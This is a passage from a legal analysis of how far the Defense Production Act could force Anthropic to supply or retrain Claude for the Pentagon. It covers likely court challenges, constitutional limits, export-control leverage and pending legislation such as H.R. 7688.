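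A real defense order could delay a release as a side effect. If the Pentagon needs most of a developer's computing capacity for two months, the public may have to wait for the next model. But Commerce's rules do not let a buyer use a rating to get more than it needs, so an order whose only purpose was to keep the developer busy would be vulnerable to a legal challenge.

A direct ban on release has a weaker basis. Under the priority power, there would be no order for the developer to perform. The government could try to use the allocation power to give the military all access and civilians none. It could cite its August 2026 ban on exporting tungsten scrap and battery waste, which also used that power to stop sales. But the scrap ban kept scarce materials available to American industry. Civilian use of an AI model takes computing capacity but does not use up the model, so banning its release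 would save little or nothing for defense.

The government has better tools for this. In June 2026, it used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models. The president can also approve a voluntary agreement among developers under Title VII. Bullock and colleagues suggest that such an agreement could include a pause or a set pace for training larger models. The Act would give the companies a defense against antitrust claims.

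### Ranking the demands

| Demand | Does the developer already supply it? | Best legal basis | Legal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Priority access on the same terms | Yes | Priority power | Strong |
| 2. The same model without usage restrictions | The model, yes; permission for the banned uses, no | Allocation power, "upon such conditions" | Uncertain, close to even |
| 3. A copy of the weights | Only if it delivers that model as a file | Compelled acceptance | Fairly strong for a delivered model, weak for any other |
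| 4. Retraining without safeguards | No, though it may sell milder adaptations | Compelled acceptance, on the broad view of "capable" | Weak |
| 5. Delaying or withholding a release | Not a request for supply | Allocation power | Very weak |

The government's legal case weakens most between the first demand, priority access, and the second. The government can seek priority access without arguing about what a product is, but for every other demand it would have to win a point that no court has decided.

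The demand to drop usage restrictions ranks second because it doesn't require the developer to build or hand over anything, and because the allocation clause at least mentions conditions. A developer would probably lose if it has allowed another customer the same use, but it has a reasonable chance of winning if its restrictions are old and it applies them to everybody.

Congress wrote Title I to supply the military. The demand to withhold a release ranks last because it is the only one of the five that would not supply the military with anything.

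The ranking of the third and fourth demands, for the weights and for retraining, is the least certain. The weights rank higher because they already exist, so the government does not have to rely on the broad view that the Act covers products a firm does not make. But retraining fits the word "services" better than weights fit "materials," and a developer that has repeatedly retrained its model for agencies would find it hard to deny performing that service. If that developer had also never let its weights leave its own data centers, a court might find a retraining order easier to uphold than an order for the weights.

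## How an order would be challenged in court

A developer that refused to follow a Title I order it thought unlawful would risk prosecution if no court had yet ruled on the order. Rozenshtein, citing Bullock, therefore expects that Anthropic would comply under protest and immediately seek a temporary restraining order, which would temporarily block enforcement until a judge could hear both sides fully. Courts can sometimes grant one within days.

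A developer could comply without conceding that the order was valid or exposing itself to lawsuits from its other customers. Section 4557 protects companies from those claims even if a court later strikes the order down. Its heading in the U.S. Code refers to "compliance with invalid regulations."

Complying under protest works badly when compliance can't be undone, as with handing over model weights. Dropping the ban on using Claude in autonomous weapons would also be hard to undo, because Anthropic could not tell whether the Pentagon had since used it that way.

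A company facing such a demand would do better to sue before it complies, during the days the Commerce Department's rules give it to accept or reject an order.

To get emergency relief, a company must show that it will probably win the case and that, without that relief, it will suffer harm that money cannot repair. The judge weighs that harm against the interests of the government and the public. A developer ordered to hand over its model weights could easily show such harm, but one ordered to provide priority access would struggle to do so, because the government would be paying for the access.

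Courts also give heavy weight to military needs. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits that lower courts had put on Navy sonar training to protect whales, because it considered the Navy's need to train more important. Even if a developer wins, the ruling may come too late to prevent harm. *The Trump Administration Is Trying To Make an Example* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, warns that even an action the courts reverse could irreversibly damage a company in a fiercely competitive market.

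### What a court can review

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a developer can ask Commerce for an adjustment or exception and can appeal within the department if Commerce refuses. The request does not suspend the order unless Commerce agrees, so it offers little protection in an emergency. The developer probably would not have to complete this process before suing. In *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993), the Supreme Court let people go straight to court unless a statute requires an internal appeal first, or an agency rule requires one and suspends the agency's decision during the appeal.

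That case concerned the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Under 50 U.S.C. 4559, "any regulation" issued under the Defense Production Act is exempt from sections 551 through 559 of title 5, the part of that law that sets procedures for making rules and deciding cases. The exemption does not cover sections 701 through 706, which let courts set aside unlawful or arbitrary agency action.

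The history of the exemption suggests that Congress limited it deliberately. Until 1992, according to the notes in the U.S. Code, Congress excluded all "functions exercised under this chapter" from nearly all of the Administrative Procedure Act. It then replaced that wording with the narrower exemption for regulations. In the main export control statute, by contrast, Congress expressly ruled out review under sections 701 through 706. The government could cite the broad heading of section 4559(a), "Exemption from Administrative Procedure Act," but a heading rarely overrides the text below it.

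Congress replaced the ordinary rulemaking procedures with a required public comment period of at least 30 days, which officials can postpone in urgent cases. Anthropic could not use that requirement to challenge an order addressed to it alone, because such an order is not a regulation.

Two limits on ordinary judicial review help the government. First, courts cannot review the president's own decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 because he is not an agency, though they can review what the commerce or defense secretary does to carry them out. Second, Congress let the president act when he "deems" an order necessary or appropriate. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court read similar wording in a law on firing CIA employees as leaving the judgment to the agency's director, though it still let the fired employee bring constitutional claims.

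A court would therefore probably decline to decide whether the Pentagon really needed Claude. It could still decide whether section 4511(a) covers the demand, whether Commerce followed its own rules and whether the order violates the Constitution.

Judges sometimes overrule the Pentagon on security matters. Endrias and Rozenshtein cite two 2021 cases in which a federal court in Washington blocked the Defense Department from designating Luokung and Xiaomi as Chinese military companies. In the Luokung case, the court thought the designation was probably arbitrary because the department had given no basis for it. These cases would help Anthropic less against a Title I order, because section 4511(a) requires the president to find so little.

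### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before the executive claims a power of vast importance. Anthropic would rely on *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling against President Trump's emergency tariffs. The Court issued it on February 20, 2026, four days before Hegseth met Amodei.

Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs of at least 10 percent on all trading partners. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property in an emergency. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that this does not include a power to impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a tariff is a tax, that Congress delegates tariff powers expressly and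 within limits, and that no president had used the 1977 law for tariffs before.

#### How the justices divided

The six justices in the majority disagreed about the doctrine. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on it. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought it unnecessary, because the president lost under an ordinary reading of the text in context. In dissent, Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued that Congress had authorized the tariffs clearly enough and that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

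Gorsuch treats the doctrine as a rule that Congress must speak clearly when it delegates an extraordinary power, while Barrett treats it as part of reading a statute sensibly and accepts less obvious clues that Congress meant to delegate.

Anthropic therefore could not count on five votes for the doctrine. Kavanaugh calculated that six justices would not apply it in foreign affairs cases, but it is unclear whether an order to an American company about software for the American military would count as one. He wrote of "national security" as well as foreign policy, which would help the government. But he also relied on an old distinction between internal and external affairs, and a dispute over a domestic company's contract looks mostly internal.

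Roberts rejected an exception for emergency statutes. He also rejected an exception for tariffs based on their effects abroad, since the Constitution gives the tariff power to Congress alone. But he accepted that Congress may intend to give the president considerable flexibility in many national security contexts, so Endrias and Rozenshtein slightly overstate his position when they write that he found no exception for "emergency or national security statutes."

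#### Why the Defense Production Act is a harder target

Congress wrote Title I to let the president direct private industry, so a court would have little reason to doubt that it includes a power to compel. In the tariff case, the government relied on two words separated by 16 others in the statute. Section 4511(a), by contrast, expressly lets the president require firms to accept contracts, and lets him allocate services "upon such conditions" as he deems necessary or appropriate.

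Part of the tariff ruling, joined by all six justices in the majority, helps the government. The Court had earlier upheld fees on oil imports under a different trade law, which lets the president take such action "as he deems necessary." The tariff ruling distinguished that law because the 1977 act has no such "sweeping, discretion-conferring language." Section 4511(a) does have such language.

Anthropic could also draw on the Court's response to the government's argument that a president who may block imports entirely must be able to take the milder step of taxing them. The Court said that a tariff differs in kind, not degree, from powers such as blocking imports. The Pentagon might similarly argue that if it can claim most of Anthropic's capacity, it can also change two terms in a contract. Anthropic could reply that deciding who gets a service first is a different kind of power from deciding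 what its maker must permit.

Kavanaugh's dissent lists four factors that courts have used to apply the doctrine:

- whether the executive is using an old statute to claim a power nobody foresaw
- how earlier administrations read the statute
- whether the agency is acting within its usual field
- whether the statutory wording is oblique or cryptic

An order for priority access raises no difficulty on any of these factors. For an order to retrain Claude without safeguards, the factors are mixed. The Pentagon is acting in its usual field when it buys military technology, and section 4511(a) is the central provision of Title I rather than an obscure one. But nobody in 1950 foresaw this use. The executive branch has also read the law inconsistently, since FEMA seems to think firms must supply unfamiliar products, while Commerce normally lets them refuse.

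An order to one company also may not be a major question. Ward (2025), in *Is Mobilization a Major Question?*, infers from the Supreme Court's ruling on student loans that a program costing $50 billion might trigger the major questions doctrine, though he calls a dollar threshold an oversimplification. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million, or 0.4 percent of that amount. The company would have to argue that the order raises a major question despite the smaller sum, because a president with the power to rewrite one developer's terms could do the same to any company.

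Ward, who runs an industrial base office at the Pentagon, fears that the doctrine threatens far more ordinary uses of the Act. He imagines a crisis over Taiwan in which the president tells the largest defense contractors to build new weapons ahead of older models and some foreign orders, and the contractors sue. They would probably lose, since Congress plainly authorized the president to put some orders ahead of others. But Ward worries mainly about delay, which even a weak lawsuit can cause.

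The doctrine would strengthen Anthropic's arguments about "conditions" and "capable," but it probably would not win the case by itself. Rozenshtein is probably right that the doctrine matters more the further an order moves from priority access.

### Presidential power and the steel seizure case

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills because steelworkers were about to strike. The Defense Production Act still had a title that allowed requisitioning, but the government did not use it and told the courts that its procedures were too cumbersome. Truman relied instead on his constitutional powers as president and commander in chief, although Ward calls the seizure the Act's most famous use. Within two months, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

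Courts now rely mainly on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will.

Congress's authorization would cover a priority order for Claude on its existing terms. An order for the weights of a model that Anthropic has never supplied to anyone would be easier to challenge, because the company could argue that a president who took them would be defying Congress's choice to let the requisition power lapse. The government would answer that Congress did not forbid anything by letting a power expire, and that the president was relying on Title I. That answer depends on the government's reading of "allocate" and "acceptance" being correct.

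If that reading failed, the government might fall back on the president's role as commander in chief. In 1952 the Court ruled that this role did not extend to keeping domestic steel production going. The Pentagon could argue that it uses Claude in military operations, whereas steel is only a raw material for weapons. But retraining a model is still production, and it happens in a private company's data centers.

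The law firm Jones Walker also says that any demand that a company sell its AI without the controls it built in would raise a *Youngstown* question. But Anthropic would be unwise to rely on this ground alone. In the company's lawsuit over the supply-chain-risk designation, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected its separation-of-powers claim, even though the court held that Hegseth had violated the statute he relied on. A claim that an order exceeds section 4511(a) is more promising.

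### Free speech

The First Amendment generally bars the government from making people express views they reject. A developer could use it more easily against an order to retrain a model than against an order to change a contract.

#### Contract terms

Anthropic told the California court that separating Claude from its usage limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded." This shows how seriously Anthropic takes the limits, but a deeply held reason for a contract term does not make the term speech.

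The government would probably cite *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006) to argue that Anthropic could supply Claude for all lawful uses and still say publicly that some are wrong. Some law schools had restricted military recruiters to protest the ban on openly gay service members, and Congress passed a law that would withhold federal funding from their universities. The Supreme Court upheld the law because it regulated what the schools did, not what they said, and they remained free to criticize the military.

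#### Training

An order to retrain Claude would affect the content of the model's output. Rozenshtein writes that if training decisions are editorial choices, an order to remove the safeguards would compel Anthropic to express values it rejects. He calls the question "genuinely unsettled."

The closest Supreme Court case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media platforms remove and rank posts. The majority reasoned that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, and that a state may not interfere to get the balance of views it prefers. But the Court sent both cases back without striking down either law, because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered.

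The majority also did not decide whether the First Amendment protects feeds that respond only to how users behave. Barrett wrote separately that curation might not be protected if a company left the decisions to an AI tool, because a human might no longer be making the expressive choice. Alito, joined by Thomas and Gorsuch, doubted that the platforms had shown their curation to be expressive.

Anthropic's position is better than that of a platform whose software promotes whatever people click on. Anthropic's staff write the principles Claude should follow and train the model on them, which looks like a human judgment about what Claude should and should not say. But nobody at Anthropic chooses Claude's individual answers, and a court might consider them too remote from the company's own views.

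The government would also argue that a military model has no public audience. An analyst reading Claude's output on a classified network would know that the Pentagon had ordered the changes and would not mistake the output for Anthropic's opinion. A model helping to steer a drone hardly seems to be expressing anything. Apple argued in 2016 that forcing it to write code was compelled speech, but no court ruled on that argument.

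If a court accepted that retraining is compelled speech, the government would normally have to show that the order was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. National defense is a compelling interest, but the government would struggle to explain why the Pentagon had to change this particular company's model. According to the undisputed account of their meeting, Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had "many other vendors to choose from."

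#### Retaliation

Anthropic could also argue that the order punished it for criticizing the administration. This claim rests on the company's public statements, so a court would not have to treat training or contract terms as speech. The California court accepted this argument in the case over the designation. Amodei had published an essay in January 2026 calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed the subject with The New York Times on February 12.

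A Title I order would be harder to portray as punishment, since the government would be paying for something it evidently wanted. The claim that it was punishment would be more plausible if the Pentagon demanded more from Anthropic than from less outspoken companies with the same restrictions.

### Property and compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. An ordinary rated order seldom raises this issue because the government pays the supplier's normal price. Customers displaced by the order probably have no claim. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steelmaker's whole output in World War I, and a buyer lost a valuable contract for some of that steel. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract but not taken it, so the government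 owed the buyer no compensation.

An order requiring a developer to drop its usage restrictions is also unlikely to count as a taking, because the developer keeps everything it owns. The developer might claim that a license for more uses is worth more money, but that is mainly a dispute about price.

A developer could argue that an order to hand over its model weights takes its property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a case about a pesticide maker's research data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment and that their value lies in the owner's ability to keep others out. On that reasoning, a developer loses something valuable when it can no longer control who has the weights, even if the government argues that it takes nothing by copying a file and leaving the original in place.

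How much the developer loses depends on what the Pentagon does with its copy of the weights. If the Pentagon kept them on a secure network and used them only for defense, fair compensation might resemble a license fee. If it gave them to a rival company to retrain, the loss could be enormous. A court would struggle to put a figure on either, because companies rarely sell the weights of their best models. The Center for American Progress reports that Anthropic's sales were running at $14 billion a year in early 2026, which suggests how much might be at stake.

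A takings claim would rarely stop an order. The Constitution lets the government take property if it pays, so the usual remedy is money, which the developer would sue for later in the Court of Federal Claims. A developer that cares more about how the military uses its model than about the price would gain little from winning.

### A supply chain risk and an essential supplier

The Center for American Progress argued that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other because Anthropic could not be both a danger to the Pentagon and essential to it. The California court used the same contradiction against the designation. It also noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, "in an array of sensitive contexts."

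Endrias and Rozenshtein find the six-month phase-out inconsistent too. They cite a Wall Street Journal report that American strikes in Iran used Anthropic's technology hours after Trump announced the ban.

The contradiction would weaken a Title I order less than it weakens the designation. To designate Anthropic, Hegseth had to find that excluding it was necessary to protect national security. Section 4511(a) does not require the government to find that a product is essential, so it could concede that it had other suppliers and still argue that Claude was useful.

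The government could also deny that there was any contradiction. An unreliable supplier is a greater risk to a military that depends on it alone. Endrias and Rozenshtein concede that a company with the power to restrict how the military uses its product during an operation "creates a single point of failure." On this view, the usage restrictions were the risk, and an order removing them would have eliminated it.

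That answer is consistent with the D.C. Circuit's view that a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive, but not with Michael's memorandum. If the Pentagon really feared that Anthropic would disable or alter Claude during an operation, making it retrain the model would be reckless.

Anthropic could use the conflicting statements as evidence that the government's stated reason for an order was a pretext. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the first Trump administration's plan to ask about citizenship in the census because it found the official explanation contrived. Anthropic's argument would be much stronger against an order issued after the February 27 ban, because Trump had announced that the government did not need the company's technology. An earlier order would have been consistent with the government's claim that it needed Claude.

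### The threat as leverage

The government may get what it wants without defending an order in court. Baker wrote that the mere availability of a power can be "sufficient leverage to achieve a result through consultation without invoking the law." Rozenshtein applies this to Hegseth, who he says did not need to win a lawsuit as long as the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior. Uncertainty about what Title I allows can put pressure on a company, because its lawyers cannot promise that it would win.

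A threat is also harder to challenge than an order. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts generally review only final decisions, and a warning at a meeting is not one. The company's customers and investors may react to the threat in the meantime. The Center for American Progress points out that the Pentagon asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin about their use of Claude the day after Hegseth met Amodei. Anthropic was preparing for a possible stock market listing at the time.

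In this case the threat failed, since Anthropic refused and the government turned to other measures. One of those measures has since become a threat itself. In October 2026, Emil Michael gave an interview for The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. He was by then a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, responsible for the government's relationship with AI companies.

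When asked, Michael agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep those companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He cited past limits on exporting encryption and described what had happened to Anthropic in June. By his account, the government learned that someone had jailbroken one of the company's models, or bypassed its safeguards, and Anthropic refused to pull the model back. Within two hours, he said, the company was under export controls.

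DiMolfetta reported that the order covered only foreign access, but Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

Export controls may be a better way to pressure an AI developer than Title I, although they cannot make it supply a model to the Pentagon, drop a usage restriction or retrain anything. They can cut off a company's revenue within hours, whereas a rated order brings revenue in. A developer also has fewer ways to challenge export controls in court, because Congress exempted them from ordinary judicial review.

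## When the powers expire and how Congress may narrow them

Most of the Defense Production Act, including Title I, terminates on a date set by 50 U.S.C. 4564 unless Congress changes the date. As of early December 2026, it was December 11. A House committee has unanimously approved H.R. 7688, which would renew the Act until 2031 and amend Title I. The bill's new emergency requirement would probably not have stopped Hegseth's threat, but some of its less prominent changes would matter to an AI developer.

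### The recent dates

Congress has renewed parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The last long renewal, passed in 2018, expired on September 30, 2025, and the powers lapsed until a stopgap law in November extended them to January 30, 2026. In December 2025, the annual defense authorization act extended them again to September 30, 2026, so Title I was in force when Hegseth met Amodei in February.

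The December 11 date comes from another stopgap, H.R. 6500, which also funds the government until that day. The text is in the Congressional Record (2026) for September 1, when the House took up the Senate's version. Section 2004 changes the date in the expiry clause from "September 30, 2026" to "December 11, 2026."

No later renewal appears to have become law. The defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027 could include one, as the previous year's did. But on December 8, three days before the deadline, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a draft without a bill number.

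The Congressional Research Service counts at least two lapses in the Act in the past 40 years, the earlier one from October 1990 to August 1991. The dates in the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* provision suggest another, because the Act expired on March 1, 1992, and Congress did not pass the next renewal until October 28 that year.

Congress backdated both of those renewals to cover the gap. A rated order that a developer ignored during a lapse might therefore turn out to have been valid. Congress could not make the refusal a crime after the fact, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, but the government might still ask a court to enforce the order from then on.

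### What a lapse stops and what survives

During a lapse, the government cannot use section 4511(a) to place new priority orders, make companies accept them, or allocate anything. Four sections of the Act are permanent:

- section 4514, which bars wage and price controls and restricts compelled work on chemical and biological warfare
- section 4557, which protects companies that comply with orders from their other customers' claims
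- section 4558, which covers voluntary agreements among companies
- section 4565, which covers government review of foreign investments

The president could therefore still approve an agreement among AI developers to slow the training of larger models, but could not force a developer to join it. A separate 1975 law also preserves the president's power over energy supplies under section 4511(c). The law preserves that power as it stood in 1975, when it covered materials and equipment but not services, so the power would be of little use for obtaining access to an AI model.

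#### Orders already placed

A lapse does not cancel existing contracts. Section 4564(c) protects the performance of "any contract, guarantee, commitment or other obligation" made under the Act before it expired. Suppose that on December 1, 2026, Anthropic accepted, under protest, a one-year contract that left out its usage restrictions. If the Act lapsed ten days later, the government could no longer compel new contracts of this kind, but Anthropic would probably still have to perform this one until the following December.

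It is less clear whether the contract would keep its priority. The government could argue that the company took on an obligation to put the order first. The company could answer that it promised only to deliver on time, and that its duty to displace other customers came from section 4511, which has lapsed. The dispute would matter if the company ran short of computing capacity. If it kept putting the Pentagon first, its other customers might argue that no valid order required this and that section 4557 therefore no longer protected the company.

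An order that the company has received but not accepted is even weaker. If a DO order had arrived on Tuesday, December 1, the developer would have had until December 22 to answer it, or until December 15 for a DX order. Both dates fall after the Act's expiry, so the developer could have waited to see whether Congress renewed the Act. If Congress had not, the developer would have entered into nothing that section 4564(c) could preserve.

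Waiting is much riskier for a company that has already broken the rules. Under section 4556(b), a lapse does not "defeat any suit, action, or prosecution" over an earlier violation. If a company willfully defied a valid order in November, prosecutors could still charge it in January, even if the powers had lapsed in between. Sections 4556 and 4564 are not on the list of permanent sections, but a court is very unlikely to conclude that rules about the effects of a lapse stop applying when the lapse begins.

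#### The information-gathering power

The power to demand information outlasts Title I. Section 4555 lets the president use it "while this chapter is in effect and for a period of two years thereafter." If the Act lapsed on December 11, 2026, and Congress never renewed it, the Commerce Department could apparently keep surveying AI developers until December 2028.

A developer could argue that section 4555 expires with the rest because it is also missing from the list of permanent sections, but that reading would make the two-year extension pointless. The developer would have a stronger case challenging the purpose of a particular survey, because the government has few new orders to administer once Title I has lapsed. It can still study what the industrial base can supply, however.

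### What H.R. 7688 would change

Representative Warren Davidson, a Republican, and four colleagues from both parties introduced H.R. 7688 on February 25, 2026, the day after Hegseth met with Amodei. The House Financial Services Committee approved an amended version 41 to 0 on April 15. The Senate had no companion bill as of August 13, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The bill would extend the Act by five years. It changes only the year in the expiry clause, and the later stopgap changed the month and day, so the Act would now expire on December 11, 2031, not on September 30, 2031, the date the Congressional Research Service gives.

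#### The emergency requirement

According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would let the president invoke Title I only to address a national emergency he has declared, a natural disaster he has declared under federal disaster law, or a public health emergency determined by the health secretary. Title I currently requires no emergency.

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) is much narrower. It adds the requirement to section 4511(b), which applies only when the president wants to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, so the Pentagon could still order Claude for its own use without an emergency. The broader reading would end routine rated orders, such as those for ships and aircraft, and 41 committee members are unlikely to have agreed to that without dissent.

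As written, the requirement would not have applied to Hegseth's threat. It might not apply to an order cutting off civilian access to an AI model either, because subsection (b) would still mention only a "material." The bill's new time limit of one year, plus a single extension of up to 180 days, might not apply to such an order either. The August 2026 ban on exporting tungsten scrap and battery waste is a better example of an order the bill would restrict.

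Even if the broader reading were correct, a president could probably satisfy the requirement. The bill covers "a national emergency declared by the President" and does not require a new one. Many emergencies stay in force for years. President Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and his successors have kept renewing it.

But the president would also have to use the powers "to address" that emergency, so an unrelated declaration would not be enough. In February 2026, Trump could hardly have relied on the trade-deficit emergency he had used for his tariffs. The Iran emergency would have been a more plausible basis, since American strikes on Iran began the day after Hegseth's deadline and the military used Claude in them. An order demanding more access to Claude to plan those strikes would address the emergency in the ordinary sense of the word.

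Hegseth's actual demand was much broader. He wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses," whether or not they related to Iran or any other conflict, and to drop its restrictions, including one on mass surveillance of Americans. A court applying the broader reading might uphold an order for Iran operations and reject the rest. Trump could have responded by declaring a new emergency about military AI, because the National Emergencies Act does not define an emergency. Congress can end a declared emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution.

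#### A requirement of necessity

A smaller edit in H.R. 7688 would have affected the threat more. It strikes "or appropriate" from section 4511(a), so the president would have to deem a contract, an allocation, or any conditions attached to an allocation "necessary" to promote the national defense.

Under the bill, the government would damage its case by admitting that it had other suppliers, as Hegseth reportedly did when he met Amodei. It would have had to argue that Claude was still necessary because replacing it in the military's most sensitive work would take months.

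The president would still be the one who "deems" the order necessary, so courts would probably give him a lot of deference. The edit would help Anthropic most if the government's statements contradicted its claim of necessity, as Trump's did when he announced the ban.

The bill would tighten the information-gathering power in a similar way. It would remove "or appropriate, in his discretion" from section 4555 and limit industry studies to information "essential" to performing them. Commerce could still ask developers about their capacity and reliability, but would find it harder to justify the open-ended questions it proposed in 2024. The bill would also bar officials from using the power to obtain sensitive personal information.

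#### Changes that would help the government

The bill would also make some orders harder to resist. It would raise the maximum fine for violating Title I from $10,000 to $100,000, which is still trivial for a large AI company. More importantly, it would require anyone challenging an action under the Act to sue only in the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit.

Anthropic lost in the D.C. Circuit after winning in a California trial court, so it would have good reason to dislike that rule. Trial courts can also hear witnesses and order the government to hand over documents. Appeals courts usually work from a written record, which would make it harder for a developer to prove that the government's stated reason for an order was a pretext.

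Another provision lets agency heads with Title I authority "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up the purchase of critical technologies. The bill takes its definition of critical technologies from the Act's section on foreign investment, which covers many technologies under export controls. The government imposed such controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, so it could argue that they qualify, though this would depend on the legal basis for the controls.

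The Congressional Research Service notes that the bill does not define "relevant." An aggressive official might use the provision to waive the Commerce Department's rule that a supplier may refuse an order for a service it does not perform. Commerce can already override that rule in a particular case. A waiver would not widen the statute, but it could remove the rule for a whole class of AI orders.

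### What the bills would do about AI

H.R. 7688 would create a Subcommittee on Emerging Technology within the Defense Production Act Committee. The subcommittee would define "covered technology" itself, after considering AI and robotics, biotechnology, cryptography and quantum computing, materials science, semiconductors, and space. It would study how these technologies affect work essential to national defense and how agencies and industries could use them to become more efficient or fix gaps in supply chains. Its findings would go into the committee's annual report.

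The subcommittee could not place or approve an order. It would mainly study AI as a tool, for example to predict parts shortages, rather than as something the government might requisition from a developer. If the subcommittee included AI in its definition, the government could cite this as evidence that AI is important to defense, which nobody disputes. That definition would not make model weights a "material," because it would apply only to the subcommittee's own work.

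The bill would also revive the National Defense Executive Reserve, which lets private experts volunteer for temporary government service. Commerce, Defense and Homeland Security would each have to set up a unit, and the units' work would have to reflect the subcommittee's reports. AI engineers could join, and their employers would have to take them back afterward. The Pentagon could use the reserve to get technical help from engineers who volunteer, but not to compel those who object to the work.

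Representative Stephen Lynch, a Democrat, introduced a separate bill, H.R. 8053, on March 24, 2026. It went to the House Financial Services Committee the same day, according to the legislation tracker wtfvote.us' *DPA Emerging Technology Act of 2026* (2026). The bill's title suggests that it covers the same subject as the subcommittee in H.R. 7688, a larger bill that the committee approved three weeks later. H.R. 7688 is therefore more likely to affect how the Act treats AI.

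Neither H.R. 7688 nor any of the other proposed amendments that the Congressional Research Service listed in February 2026 would settle whether Title I covers AI models. H.R. 7688's amendments to Title I do not mention AI, and the bill leaves the definitions of materials, services and facilities unchanged. One of the other proposals, S. 3600, would add housing to the definition of national defense, which shows how easily Congress can name a new subject. A sentence stating whether the president may use Title I to change a supplier's usage restrictions would do more to resolve a dispute like Anthropic's than anything in H.R. 7688.

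### The 2026 orders on munitions and energy

Trump invoked the Act several times in 2026 for other purposes, and readers of the headlines could mistake those actions for uses of the powers Hegseth had threatened to use. In June he invoked it to increase weapons supplies after the war with Iran strained reserves of munitions, including interceptor missiles, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026).

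Trump's June 11 memorandum to Hegseth relied on a finding that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Section 4558 requires this finding before the president can arrange voluntary agreements among companies. That section is in Title VII, so the memorandum did not force any weapons maker to accept an order, and it is not evidence of what Title I can compel an AI developer to do.

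The April 2026 energy determinations, including one on natural gas, relied on Title III's voluntary incentives, according to the Congressional Research Service. A petroleum order would be a poor precedent for AI even if it rested on Title I, because oil is plainly a material and section 4511(c) has separate rules for energy.
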